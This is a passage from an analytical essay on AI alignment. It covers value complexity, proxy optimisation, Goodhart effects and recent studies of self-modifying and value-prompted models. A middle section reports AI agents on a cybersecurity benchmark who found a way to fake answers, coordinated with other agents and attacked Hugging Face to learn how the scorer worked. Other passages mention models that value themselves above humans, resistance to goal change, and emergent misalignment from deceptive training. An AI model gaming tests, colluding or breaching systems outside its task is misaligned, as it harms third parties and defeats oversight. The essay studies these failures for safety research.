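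Muehlhauser and Helm put more hope in the values people would have after reflection than in the ones they have now. If Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't, a system that served her well would perhaps ignore the craving. Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that an AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. Muehlhauser and Helm think extrapolation might remove accidents of evolution and culture and leave something simpler. They also list many unsolved problems, such as whose values to extrapolate and how.

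### Wei Dai's two doubts

Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy on LessWrong, has taken this hope further and asked whether the values people would keep are complex at all. Some of the brain's complexity has nothing to do with what anyone wants, such as the tics of someone with Tourette's syndrome or exactly how easily a person gets hooked on gambling. Anyone who argues that values are complex because brains are complex has to show that much of that complexity would survive reflection, even in people who would prefer to get rid of it.

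A critic answered that brains hold a huge amount of data, and that expecting it all to reduce to a simple rule is like expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner. Dai's side could reply that air has no tendency to become more ordered, whereas people who reflect do try to make their principles simpler and more consistent. I don't think the analogies or the counting argument settle the question, because reflection may or may not simplify values.

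The practical difference is smaller than it seems, because designers can't write down a simple answer that nobody knows yet. Until someone finds it, they can pass on only their own complicated uncertainty. Dai argues that if the answer is simple, designers might find it within a few decades and then program it directly, but that nobody should attempt this if the answer is complex.

Small tasks can also need detailed instructions. Someone who asks an AI for a cheeseburger also wants it not to kill the neighbor's dog for the meat. Dai suggested a crude fix: penalize anything of consequence that leaves a fixed area, apart from the cheeseburger. He thought a description of what he really wanted might even be simpler than full instructions for doing one job and leaving everything else alone. Yudkowsky argues that if nobody can tell an AI to paint all the cars pink without risking that it fills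 galaxies with pink cars, the problem also affects people with modest plans.

Dai also doubts that complex values necessarily lead to a complex world. He imagines an alien with every human value and one more, an overwhelming desire to fill the universe with pure pleasure. As long as the alien can't do this, it seems like anyone else. If it hands its values to a superintelligent AI, the future is very simple, even though its values are more complex than ours.

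No single desire has to be overwhelming for this to happen. Take a system that maximizes

log(art) + log(friendship) + 0.001 × pleasure

where each word stands for the units of resources it spends on that thing, and the logarithms are natural ones. An extra unit of art adds about 1/art, so the tenth unit adds roughly 0.1 and the thousandth roughly 0.001. An extra unit of pleasure always adds 0.001. The system therefore buys art and friendship until it has 1,000 units of each, and spends everything after that on pleasure.

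| Budget | Art | Friendship | Pleasure | Share spent on pleasure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 80% |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1,000 | 998,000 | 99.8% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1,000 | 999,998,000 | 99.9998% |

Anyone who watched this system with a budget of 2,000 units would conclude that it cared only about art and friendship. With a billion units, the amount of art is the same, but the universe consists almost entirely of pleasure.

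Dai suggested that if only a few human values keep growing with resources, designers could build an AI with just those and get nearly all the value. In the example, cutting art and friendship to one unit each loses only about 12 points out of a million. But Dai recognized that this works only because the formula adds the values together. If the system instead maximized art × friendship × pleasure, so that pleasure counted for nothing in a life without friends, it would spend a third of its resources on each, however many it had, and leaving one out would reduce the total to zero. A varied future therefore depends on how values combine as well as on how many there are, and nobody knows how human values would combine at that scale.

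### When the description comes from data

Most of these arguments date from a time when people imagined programmers writing an AI's goal by hand. Yudkowsky had already recommended in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* that systems learn human values in detail. Language models now learn a good deal about those values from novels and other text, so nobody has to write a short definition of friendship for them. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that such systems need to understand early in their development what people mean by "helpfulness", "harmlessness" and "honesty".

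If a model has learned a million concepts and one of them is close to "what people value", designers need only about 20 bits to pick it out, however complex the concept is, since 2^20 is roughly a million. Some critics of Yudkowsky conclude that specifying human values was never the hard part, because current models already answer everyday moral questions sensibly. Yudkowsky replies that even if designers had a system that judged outcomes perfectly, they would still lack a way to make an AI want the outcomes that system rated highly.

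Both sides accept that a model can have the concept without having it as a goal, but they disagree about how hard it is to turn the concept into a goal. A learned concept is a much larger target than a single point among all possible goals, so the coin-tossing figure of one in 10^30 no longer applies. But training rewards behavior rather than letting anyone write the 20 bits directly, and whichever concept best fits the rewarded behavior may become the goal.

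Several concepts may fit the training data equally well. "What people want", "what people say they want" and "what gets a high rating" agree in most ordinary conversations, and no number of examples on which they agree can separate them. *Complexity of value* illustrates the same difficulty with a goal that takes 1,000 bytes to state. If 50 of those bytes make no difference in any training case, the data don't determine them, and something else will. Designers can look for cases where the concepts differ, such as a patient who asks for reassurance but needs bad news. This only works if they think of the case and the person who scores it prefers the bad news.

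## How a goal can pass its tests and still fail

Designers who can't write down everything they want can give a system a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. The same proxy may work well while the system is weak but lead to disaster once the system is strong.

### What happens to whatever the proxy leaves out

Suppose a school divides 30 hours a week among reading (a hours), arithmetic (b hours) and play (c hours). Suppose also that the true value of a timetable is a × b × c, since children who never play are badly off however well they read. The best timetable gives ten hours to each. But the school's inspectors test only reading and arithmetic, so they ask the AI that sets the timetable to maximize the proxy a × b.

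| Timetable (a, b, c) | Proxy (a × b) | True value (a × b × c) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (8, 8, 14) | 64 | 896 |
| (9, 9, 12) | 81 | 972 |
| (10, 10, 10) | 100 | 1,000 |
| (11, 11, 8) | 121 | 968 |
| (14, 14, 2) | 196 | 392 |
| (15, 15, 0) | 225 | 0 |

An AI that can make only small changes might move from ten hours of each to (11, 11, 8). The proxy rises by 21% and the true value falls by about 3%, which parents might not notice. An AI that can rearrange the whole week goes to (15, 15, 0), where the proxy is at its highest and the true value is zero. The true value also falls faster as play time shrinks. Losing the first two hours of play lowers it by 32 points, and losing the last two lowers it by 392.

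If the school starts with too much play, the early results are even more misleading. The proxy and the true value rise together from (8, 8, 14) to (10, 10, 10), so inspectors who checked the AI then would have good evidence that their proxy worked, even though the AI would later remove play altogether by optimizing the same proxy.

### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that something similar happens with any proxy that leaves something out, given certain assumptions. They describe the world by a list of attributes, all of which a person cares about, and give a system a proxy that depends on only some of them. They assume that

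- more of any attribute is always better for the person, and more of any attribute in the proxy always raises the proxy;
- the attributes compete for limited resources, so having less of one always makes room for a little more of another;
- each attribute has a minimum below which it can't fall; and
- the system keeps the same proxy and eventually pushes it as high as it will go.

They first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. If any playtime were left in the timetable, the AI could raise the proxy by swapping a little of it for reading, so the timetable wouldn't be final.

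This need not be a disaster, because the minimum might be tolerable. If the law required eight hours of play, the AI would have to stop at (11, 11, 8). By a second theorem, the system will end up below a given level of value, however low, if two further conditions hold. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. (Formally, the set of possible states that are at least that good is compact, meaning closed and bounded.) The second is that at least one missing attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns are the main way to meet the first condition. The more there is of an attribute, the less value an extra unit adds for the resources it takes.

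Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply this to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The site's true value is the sum of its scores on all four, and the squares of those scores can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the designers measure only the first two. The total can rise to 20, when all four scores are 5. If diversity and well-being then fall to zero, it drops to about 14, below where it started.

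The assumption that attributes compete is the easiest to doubt, because good things often go together. Children who read well may also invent better games, for example. But a system that keeps improving its proxy will use up the changes that help everything, leaving only trade-offs. The theorem describes that end point but not how soon a real system would reach it.

They also suggest two remedies. One is to forbid the system to change anything outside the proxy. For example, if play has to stay at ten hours, every increase in a × b also increases a × b × c. But the designers would have to protect things they didn't think to list.

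The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. If inspectors saw play fall to eight hours, they could start testing play. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular updates can produce steady improvement if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how quickly people respond. People must also remain able to change the proxy. A self-improving system might well violate the last two conditions, since it could act much faster than people do and, by Omohundro's argument, would have a reason to resist a new goal.

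### Why tests miss the problem

Testers can try a system only on the options it has at the time, and a more capable system has more options. Eckersley notes in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that a formula combining total and average well-being might suit today's population and fail once technology allows a much larger one. Suppose a system scores a world by adding total well-being, in billions, to eight times average well-being. For 8 billion people with a well-being of 10 each, the score is 80 + 80 = 160. If testers offer it a world with twice as many people, each half as happy, the score is 80 + 40 = 120, and the system sensibly refuses.

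If the system then learns how to support 8 trillion people with a well-being of 0.1 each, that option scores 800 + 0.8, so the system prefers a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. The formula hasn't changed, but nobody could have tested this choice while the system had no way to carry it out.

Even the options that exist are far too many to check. Thirty yes-or-no features can be combined in 2^30, or more than a billion, ways. Checking one combination a second would take 34 years, and with ten more features the check would take about a thousand times as long.

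Testers usually rely on a sample. If a system passes a million random tests without a failure, they can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 3 combinations in a million. That would be excellent for most products, but there could still be about 3,200 bad combinations among the billion. A system that searches for high scores doesn't choose combinations at random, so it will seek out any bad ones that score well.

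Suppose one outcome in a million is worthless but gets the highest possible score.

| Outcomes the system compares | Chance that it finds at least one worthless winner |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | more than 99.9% |

The weakest of these systems would pass almost any test, even though its scoring rule has the same flaw as the others'. Testers are more likely to find the flaw if they search for worthless outcomes that score highly, perhaps with the help of another AI. But that AI would have to search about as well as the system being tested, and someone would still have to recognize that an outcome was worthless.

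### Wrong goals and wrongly learned goals

A system can fail because its designers rewarded the wrong thing. Websites often rank posts by how much people click on or watch them, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite evidence that this encourages clickbait and misinformation. The ranking system is doing what its designers rewarded, and longer training would lead it to do more of the same.

A system can also learn the wrong goal from the right reward. Suppose a robot is rewarded only for picking up a red mug, which is always on the top shelf during training. The robot might learn to want the mug or to want to reach the top shelf, and either goal would earn full reward. If someone later leaves the mug on the table, a robot that learned the second goal will ignore it and climb to the shelf. The designers rewarded what they wanted, but their training examples didn't separate getting the mug from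 reaching the shelf. The dispute about smiling faces involved a similar gap in the examples.

Fixing the website requires a better measure, while fixing the robot requires more varied practice with the same one. The robot's mistake is also easier to catch, because its score collapses as soon as the mug moves, whereas the website's score keeps rising while things get worse.

In practice it can be hard to tell which has happened. Suppose a robot learns to want the reward signal itself. It would pick up mugs only while that was the easiest way to get the signal. If it then found a way to cheat, its designers might blame the reward for allowing this, or the training for not teaching the robot to care about mugs.

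### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face mentioned earlier, AI agents tried to pass a test instead of doing the task it was meant to measure. OpenAI was running its agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one particular weakness and submit a hidden piece of data as proof. Its instructions ruled out any other method. According to ExploitGym's developers, some 30 to 40% of the targets unintentionally can't be broken into that way.

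OpenAI first said on July 21 that the models had broken in to get the test solutions, according to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate, expected to find the same. She lists this expectation among the things she got wrong in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026).

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that within hours of starting to share messages, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct data for any task without solving it. But they believed that the automatic scorer would also read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating, so they spent the next few days on the scorer. Most of those who attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators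 could tell, OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the cheat would have passed from the start, and a perfect score would not have shown whether the agents could do the tasks.

The agents knew that the attack was unethical and outside their task. This is good evidence that they understood what OpenAI wanted and did something else, which fits the earlier point that a system can know what people meant without adopting it as a goal.

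It is much weaker evidence about what the agents wanted for its own sake. Some of them risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest, which doesn't fit well with the idea that each wanted the highest score for itself. They may have wanted the whole group to pass, or they may have helped because OpenAI had trained them to work together in some situations or because they took messages from other agents as instructions. In a summary of the full report, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Nearly all their tricks were aimed at the automatic scorer.

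We also don't know how typical these agents were. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, and only a minority used the message board where agents planned the attack. Those who looked for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task. Of the 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack, more than 90% soon joined in. Joining was therefore normal for agents in that position, but we can't infer from this what the others would have done. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model most participants ran on as an internal research prototype, not intended for release. The investigators also relied on AI agents to read most of the records, and warn that these agents sometimes interpreted them too charitably.

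The investigation didn't cover how the behavior arose in training, so nobody can say whether the training rewarded the wrong thing or the agents learned the wrong lesson from a sensible reward. METR had asked for this kind of inquiry in July, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Whether a small error loses everything

The timetable loses all its value because a single factor falls to zero. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that human values are similar, because losing any one of several parts would make the future worthless. He doesn't claim this of every part. His examples include boredom and the wish for feelings to be about something real. A mind without that wish might be content to feel that it had found the perfect lover or helped a friend when neither had happened. He also imagines a mind with every human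 value except the value of conscious experience. It might go on making discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he isn't sure that such a mind is possible.

Carlsmith looks for a general argument behind these examples. The closest he has seen is "extremal Goodhart", a version of Goodhart's law (roughly, that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it). Two goals may agree closely on the outcomes a weak system can reach, but that agreement may break down in the much larger space a strong system searches. If it breaks down completely, the best outcome for one goal is no better for the other than a random one, and most random arrangements of matter are worthless to us. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument airtight, because it leaves unexplained when and why the agreement would break down.

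How much optimization it takes before a flawed goal causes problems depends on how far the goal differs from human values. An AI that only makes paperclips does little that humans value, even if it optimizes weakly. But Carlsmith suggests imagining an AI whose goal is to be helpful, harmless and honest, with slightly odd concepts of each. In everyday work it might behave almost exactly as people wish, and it is much less clear how strongly it would have to optimize before the difference mattered. Some goals also have a natural stopping point. An AI whose goal is to have at least one paperclip doesn't need a galaxy's resources to achieve it. And an AI that gave some weight to what people want might leave them a good deal, even if its other goals were wrong.

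Carlsmith then applies the argument to humans. Nothing in it is specific to machines, so if small differences in values are disastrous, they should be disastrous between people too. He has friends who would be happy with a universe of people in experience machines (devices that give them whatever experiences they like), but Yudkowsky thinks that future would have no value. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, agree on most everyday questions with negative utilitarians, who care only about suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

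Taken to its conclusion, the argument would make nearly everyone a paperclip maximizer from everyone else's point of view. It would even apply to the same person at different times, since reading a book or falling in love can change someone's values a little. Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and thinks a great many humans would use such power to create something far better than paperclips. But anyone who agrees with him has to explain why the argument doesn't apply to humans. Perhaps people come to agree when they reflect, which is an open question, or perhaps their desires are easily satisfied. Either might also be true of some AI systems.

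This is a good argument against the idea that any error is fatal. It doesn't show that AI systems are as close to us as other humans are, and Carlsmith accepts that their starting points may be worryingly different.

### Grace's objection

Katja Grace, who researches the risks of AI, points out that Yudkowsky's examples each remove one value entirely, which is a rather specific kind of small difference. She also objects more broadly that a learned model can be imperfect and still be good enough. People who learn a language from experience make plenty of mistakes, but they don't usually miss a whole category of words, such as verbs.

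The school shows why the kind of error matters. Suppose the AI learns the value of a timetable from examples and gets all three subjects, but with the wrong weights:

| Goal the AI learns | Timetable it chooses | True value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a × b × c | (10, 10, 10) | 1,000 |
| a^1.1 × b × c^0.9 | (11, 10, 9) | 990 |
| a^1.5 × b × c^0.5 | (15, 10, 5) | 750 |
| a × b | (15, 15, 0) | 0 |

Each timetable is already the best one for its goal, so more optimization would not make the second row worse than 990. Only the AI that leaves out play completely loses everything.

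Random errors can also do little harm. Suppose a model's score for each outcome is its true value plus a random error, both follow a bell curve, and the errors are typically half as large as the real differences between outcomes. If a system picks the highest-scoring of a billion outcomes, the true value of its pick will on average be about 89% as far above the mean as that of the best outcome available.

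But other errors get worse with more optimization. The bell curve makes very large errors extremely rare, but if one outcome in a million fools the model completely, as in the earlier table, a system that compares a billion outcomes will almost certainly choose a worthless one. A small unwanted addition to the goal can also dominate as resources grow, as the liking for pleasure did in the earlier example with art and friendship. If that liking were a training mistake, nobody would notice it in a system with a small budget.

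So Grace's objection refutes the claim that every error is fatal. How reassuring that is depends on whether training tends to get the weights slightly wrong or to leave things out and add things that don't belong, and we can't tell which from the arithmetic.

### How narrow the target is

A system could avoid all the worst outcomes and still fall far short of the best ones. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) compare futures with one that goes exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of what they expect. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half that value and a "eutopia" if it has at least 90%. They define these fractions by gambles, so a future has less than half the value of a eutopia if a coin toss between eutopia and near-term extinction is better than getting that future for certain.

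They then describe a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people are wonderfully happy and free to live almost as they like. War and environmental destruction have ended, and animals suffer very little. Most people would call this a triumph, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think it could contain a flaw that loses most of the possible value:

- It might be too small. If more happy lives are always better, a future that stays in one solar system could have less than a billionth of the value of one that fills the galaxy.
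- It might mistreat digital minds, which could greatly outnumber biological people.
- It might be wrong about what makes a life go well, and produce bliss without friendship or knowledge, or the reverse.
- It might be full of nearly identical lives when variety matters.

They suggest treating the value of the future as a product of many factors, as with the school's timetable. If there are ten factors and a future scores 90% on each, its overall value is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so it isn't mostly great. A future that scores 100% on nine factors and 10% on the tenth averages 91% but has a value of only 10%.

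Human approval is a poor test for such flaws. For most of the time since farming began, people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or brutal punishments, and often even the victims didn't see these as wrong. People in a common-sense utopia might be equally unaware of their own society's flaws. An AI that learned to produce futures people approve of could pass every test they gave it and still miss most of the good that was possible.

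But the result depends heavily on the standard. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious. If they are right, people should turn down many futures that seem wonderful for a gamble with a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction, which very few would do. Moral theories also disagree about the flaws on the list, so one theory may count as an improvement what another counts as a disaster.

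A self-improving AI with slightly wrong weights might still bring about a future with friendship, knowledge, freedom and many kinds of life, because a fairly wide range of futures have these things. Far fewer futures are close to the best possible, and humans might fail to reach one of those even without AI.

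## What training on human data changes

How close a system's goals end up to human values depends partly on its starting goals, and a language model's starting goals aren't random. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in a huge amount of mostly human-written text. They then train it on example answers and ratings until it behaves like a helpful assistant. The newest version of the attractor claim is that this training puts a system near human values before it begins to improve itself, and that self-improvement then keeps it there.

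### How human data might supply the attractor

A network that predicts human text well has to learn much about what people approve of, fear and argue over. This is the basis for Heylighen's view that human writing carries values along with knowledge. The second stage of training gets the model to act on some of this knowledge. If the model later writes instructions or training examples for a successor, it will draw on the same idea of good behavior, so the successor should resemble the model.

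This claim is much weaker than the claim that any intelligent system would come to share human values. It could hold even if the basin of attraction were tiny compared with the range of possible goals, as long as training puts the system inside it. The claim is close to Christiano's argument that a roughly helpful system would repair itself, except that here human data provides the starting point and perhaps some of the pull.

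People who find the claim plausible often think that human values come from a fairly simple learning process. Brains can learn physics, which they didn't evolve to do, so much of their learning must be general. Networks with different designs tend to form similar internal representations when they learn from similar data. If people get most of their values from a general learning process and a life among other people, another general learning process might learn similar values from records of such lives.

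It is reasonable to argue that an AI trained on human data will learn human concepts. The argument is weaker for motives, since a network can represent what people want without wanting it. Children also learn from hunger, pain and the pleasure of company, which text only describes.

A related hope is that a model trained on human text might not maximize anything. If someone asks it to plan a birthday party, it can suggest what a sensible person would, without searching all possible parties for the highest-scoring one. A slightly wrong idea of a good party does little harm if the system isn't searching hard. But developers also train models to get results on difficult tasks, which rewards searching hard.

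Whether human data keeps pulling models toward human values depends on how much of it each new generation learns from. Suppose the gap between a model's values and those in human text starts at zero, and every generation adds an error of one point. Suppose also that each generation trains on a mix of human text and its predecessor's output, and inherits the predecessor's gap in proportion to that output's share of the mix. If half of the training material is human, a gap of g becomes 0.5g + 1, as in the earlier example of a system that repairs half its gap.

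| Share of human text | Gap after 10 generations | Gap after 100 | Where it settles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 6.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.6 | 63 | 100 |
| 0% | 10 | 100 | it keeps growing |

Real training is unlikely to mix values this neatly, but the example shows that human data could act as an attractor as long as successors keep learning from it. A system that learned from human text only once would have a good starting point but nothing to bring it back if its values later drifted. The pull would also weaken if AI systems wrote a growing share of the text treated as human.

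### Six models rewrite their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) studied a limited form of self-modification. He gave six models the tools to rewrite their own system prompts, which started out empty. In each round, a model drafted a new prompt, tried it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopted or rejected it. It could also declare that it was finished.

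Each model worked under three sets of instructions. "Freedom" gave it no goal, "happiness" asked it to make itself happier, and "improvement" asked for a better version of itself but let the model decide what "better" meant. With three runs of each kind per model, there were 54 runs, nearly all with a limit of 20 versions. In 31 of them, the model declared itself finished:

| Model | Freedom | Happiness | Improvement | All runs |
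| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 of 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 9 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 9 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 9 |

The two Claude models account for 18 of the 31. They also rejected about 70% of their own drafts, while GPT-4o rejected fewer than 4%. Whether a run ended seems to have depended more on the model than on its instructions.

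The runs that didn't end developed in different ways. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101 versions, and the prompt stayed around 200 to 300 words while about 30% of its vocabulary changed with each version. GPT-5.1's happiness prompts kept growing, in one case to 2,813 words. In one happiness run, Gemini invented a character called the Weaver, replaced it with a Gardener because a tapestry can't grow, and returned to earlier characters every four or five versions. If the repetition were exact, mathematicians would call it a cycle, which never settles on one prompt.

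The values in the prompts changed less than the wording. Honesty, clarity and curiosity each appeared in at least five of every model's nine runs, and were present from the first version. Helpfulness fell just short because GPT-4o expressed it in only four runs. No model wrote a prompt that valued deception or power. However, 22 of the 54 runs dropped at least one of honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty after an earlier version had mentioned it.

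Stroganov also checked which of 14 groups of value words appeared in each final prompt. He measured the overlap between two prompts by dividing the number of groups they shared by the number that appeared in either. If one prompt mentions honesty, curiosity and care, and another mentions honesty, curiosity and safety, they share two groups out of four, so the overlap is 0.5. The average overlap was 0.59 for two runs of the same model and 0.48 for runs of different models.

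If all six models had been converging on the same point, these two figures should have been about equal. The difference is modest but very unlikely to be chance, which suggests that each model has its own tendencies within a range they all share. The 0.48 is harder to interpret because the experiment had no comparison text, such as company mission statements, which might also mention honesty and care.

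The models seem to have had these values before they rewrote anything. Stroganov asked five of the models (Gemini was no longer available) about their values without letting them rewrite anything, and each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to the other models' answers. This supports the claim that training sets the starting point, but it is not evidence that self-improvement moved the models towards human values.

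### What the shared values amount to

All six models had already been trained as assistants when the experiment began. Their developers had presumably rewarded honest and helpful answers, so the results can't show how much of the outcome came from human text and how much from this later training. Running the same loop on a network that had only learned to predict text would help separate the two.

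The experiment couldn't measure a basin of attraction either, because every run started from the same empty prompt. Measuring one would require starting runs from different prompts, including some that praised flattery or cruelty, and seeing whether the model removed the praise.

The weights also stayed the same throughout, so however strange a prompt became, the network that wrote the next one still had everything it had learned in training. The fixed weights may have acted as a safeguard, like the clean copy of a goal that a careful system keeps. A system that retrained its own weights could lose that safeguard.

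Perhaps the most serious limitation is that Stroganov measured what the prompts stated, and a model can write about honesty without being honest. He ran one test of behavior, on a sample of the improvement runs. Each model answered one of its own test questions under an old prompt and under the one that replaced it, then judged which answer was better without knowing which prompt had produced it. Stroganov counted a preference only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped. In 20 comparisons, GPT-4o never had a consistent preference, even though it had described its changes as major advances. In 18 comparisons, GPT-5.1 preferred the answer from the older prompt eight times and the one from the newer prompt three times. If the models can't tell whether a change has made them better, their judgment that they are finished is weak evidence that they are.

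It is also debatable whether honesty, clarity and curiosity amount to human values. They are good professional virtues, but they leave out most of Frankena's list, including friendship, beauty and freedom. The models mentioned users in 2,131 different sentences and people or humanity in only 187. Even the interest in users depended on the instructions. On average, 99% of a model's improvement prompts mentioned the user, compared with 31% of its happiness prompts. This suggests that much of the apparent concern for users came from the assistant role. The models may still have cared about users, though, since someone writing about their own happiness might not mention their customers.

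### Values in a coding agent's instructions

Stated values matter only if they affect what a system does. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) tested whether they do, using agents running on Claude Opus 5. Each agent improved a program over 15 sessions of up to half an hour, starting each session from the code saved in the previous one.

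The agents' instructions included one of four short statements of values, based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values: openness to change, conservation (roughly, security and tradition), self-enhancement (achievement and power) and self-transcendence (concern for others). Some agents instead read a sentence telling them they had no values, and others read irrelevant text about as long as the value statements. Liang and colleagues ran each version ten times on each of six tasks, which included packing circles into a square and playing the number game 2048. They restored the statement before every session so that the agents couldn't change it.

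Across all tasks, an agent with the openness statement had about a 69% chance of outscoring one with no values. The chance was about 36% for conservation and 42% for self-transcendence. Self-enhancement made no clear difference.

The statements also changed what the agents built. In one programming contest problem, agents had to draw a polygon that caught as many points of one kind as possible while avoiding another kind. All ten openness agents switched to a more flexible way of searching for shapes, while all ten conservation agents kept a simpler method based on columns. Because each session built on the last, a few sentences about values had a growing effect on the code. On five of the six tasks, programs written under the same values resembled one another more by the last session than after the first. On the polygon problem, agents with the same values wrote 20% of a program's five closest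 matches after the first session and 33% by the last, compared with about 15% expected by chance.

Values mattered more when the agents could change more of the program. In the game 2048, the average scores for the different statements spanned 1.81 standard deviations when agents could rewrite the whole program, but 0.70 when they could only adjust its settings. This is just one game, but the result fits the idea that a difference in values can stay hidden until a system has enough freedom to act on it.

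Liang and colleagues suggest that future systems could search for the value statements that produce the best performance. On these results, such a search would favor openness and might drop concern for others. The evidence that it would drop concern for others is weak, since the effect was small and the statement was about how to write code. But the search would select values for their effect on performance, whether or not people shared them.

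In a follow-up on the polygon problem, the agents could edit their own values between sessions. The average scores moved closer together:

| Starting values | Score with fixed values | Score with editable values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Self-transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Irrelevant text | 549,616 | 542,313 |
| Self-enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
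| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

The gap between the best and worst versions fell from about 60,000 points to about 20,000. The scores converged, but the values may not have, because agents with different values can get the same score. In a preliminary reading, the edited statements had grown to several times their original length, and most had become highly specific to the task. The agents seem to have turned general values into advice about drawing polygons. If a system improving itself for a narrow purpose did the same, its original values could gradually give way to whatever served that purpose.

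### Other places where a model can settle

Training on human data may also leave a model with preferences that its developers didn't want. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers then tried to fit a utility function to each model's choices.

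In their method, the utility of an outcome x varies around an average μ with variance σ², to allow for inconsistent answers. The chance that a model picks x over y is then

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns a number into a probability using the bell curve. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If this formula predicts choices that the researchers didn't use to fit it, the preferences are fairly coherent.

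Larger models had more coherent preferences. If a model chose by tossing a coin, any three outcomes would have a 25% chance of forming a circle, like the driver's preferences among Memphis, New York and Chicago. The largest models' preferences formed circles less than 1% of the time. But Mazeika and colleagues also report cases in which models valued themselves above humans, or had preferences opposed to the interests of particular people, even though developers had trained them to behave well.

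When Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the values of a citizens' assembly, its political bias fell, including in situations that weren't part of the training. The model's preferences could therefore be changed, but people had to notice the bias and choose which values to train toward.

This method has limitations. The models had to answer "A" or "B", so they couldn't reply that they had no preference or that the question made little sense. Asking each question with the options in both orders helps, because a model that always picks the first option will then look indifferent. But a model might also answer as it thinks an AI in a quiz would, in which case the results describe a consistent character that it may not play elsewhere. Choosing between two sentences is also very different from making a decision with real consequences. The results are good evidence that the answers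 have a structure, but weaker evidence of what the models would do with power.

Further training can also move a model far from where it started. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant slipped security flaws into its code without telling the user. The resulting model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans and by giving dangerous advice. It did so in about 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions. When the users in the training examples instead asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, the broader change didn't appear. This suggests that the model learned something about the kind of character who would deceive a user, as well as how to write insecure code.

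Human text may not supply a single attractor. People write about murderers, con artists and cruel robots as well as friends, and a model that learns from all of it can learn to imitate any of them. Assistant training teaches the model to play one character, but a fairly small amount of further training may bring out another.

The change can also be reversed. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a few hundred examples of good behavior were enough to restore a model that had gone wrong in this way. If it takes so little to move a model in either direction, the starting point may be only a weak attractor. Easy reversal helps developers who notice a problem, but a model that chooses its own training might not select the good examples if it had taken on a malicious character.

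### When AI systems do the correcting

Someone still has to find the training that fixes a particular problem, and AI systems can now do some of this work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) assigned AI agents to correct ten kinds of bad behavior in small language models, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and revealing private information.

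Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem at the same time. Each agent read about earlier methods, proposed its own, and trained the small model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result on three to five public benchmarks, and the agents could see one another's results before they tried again.

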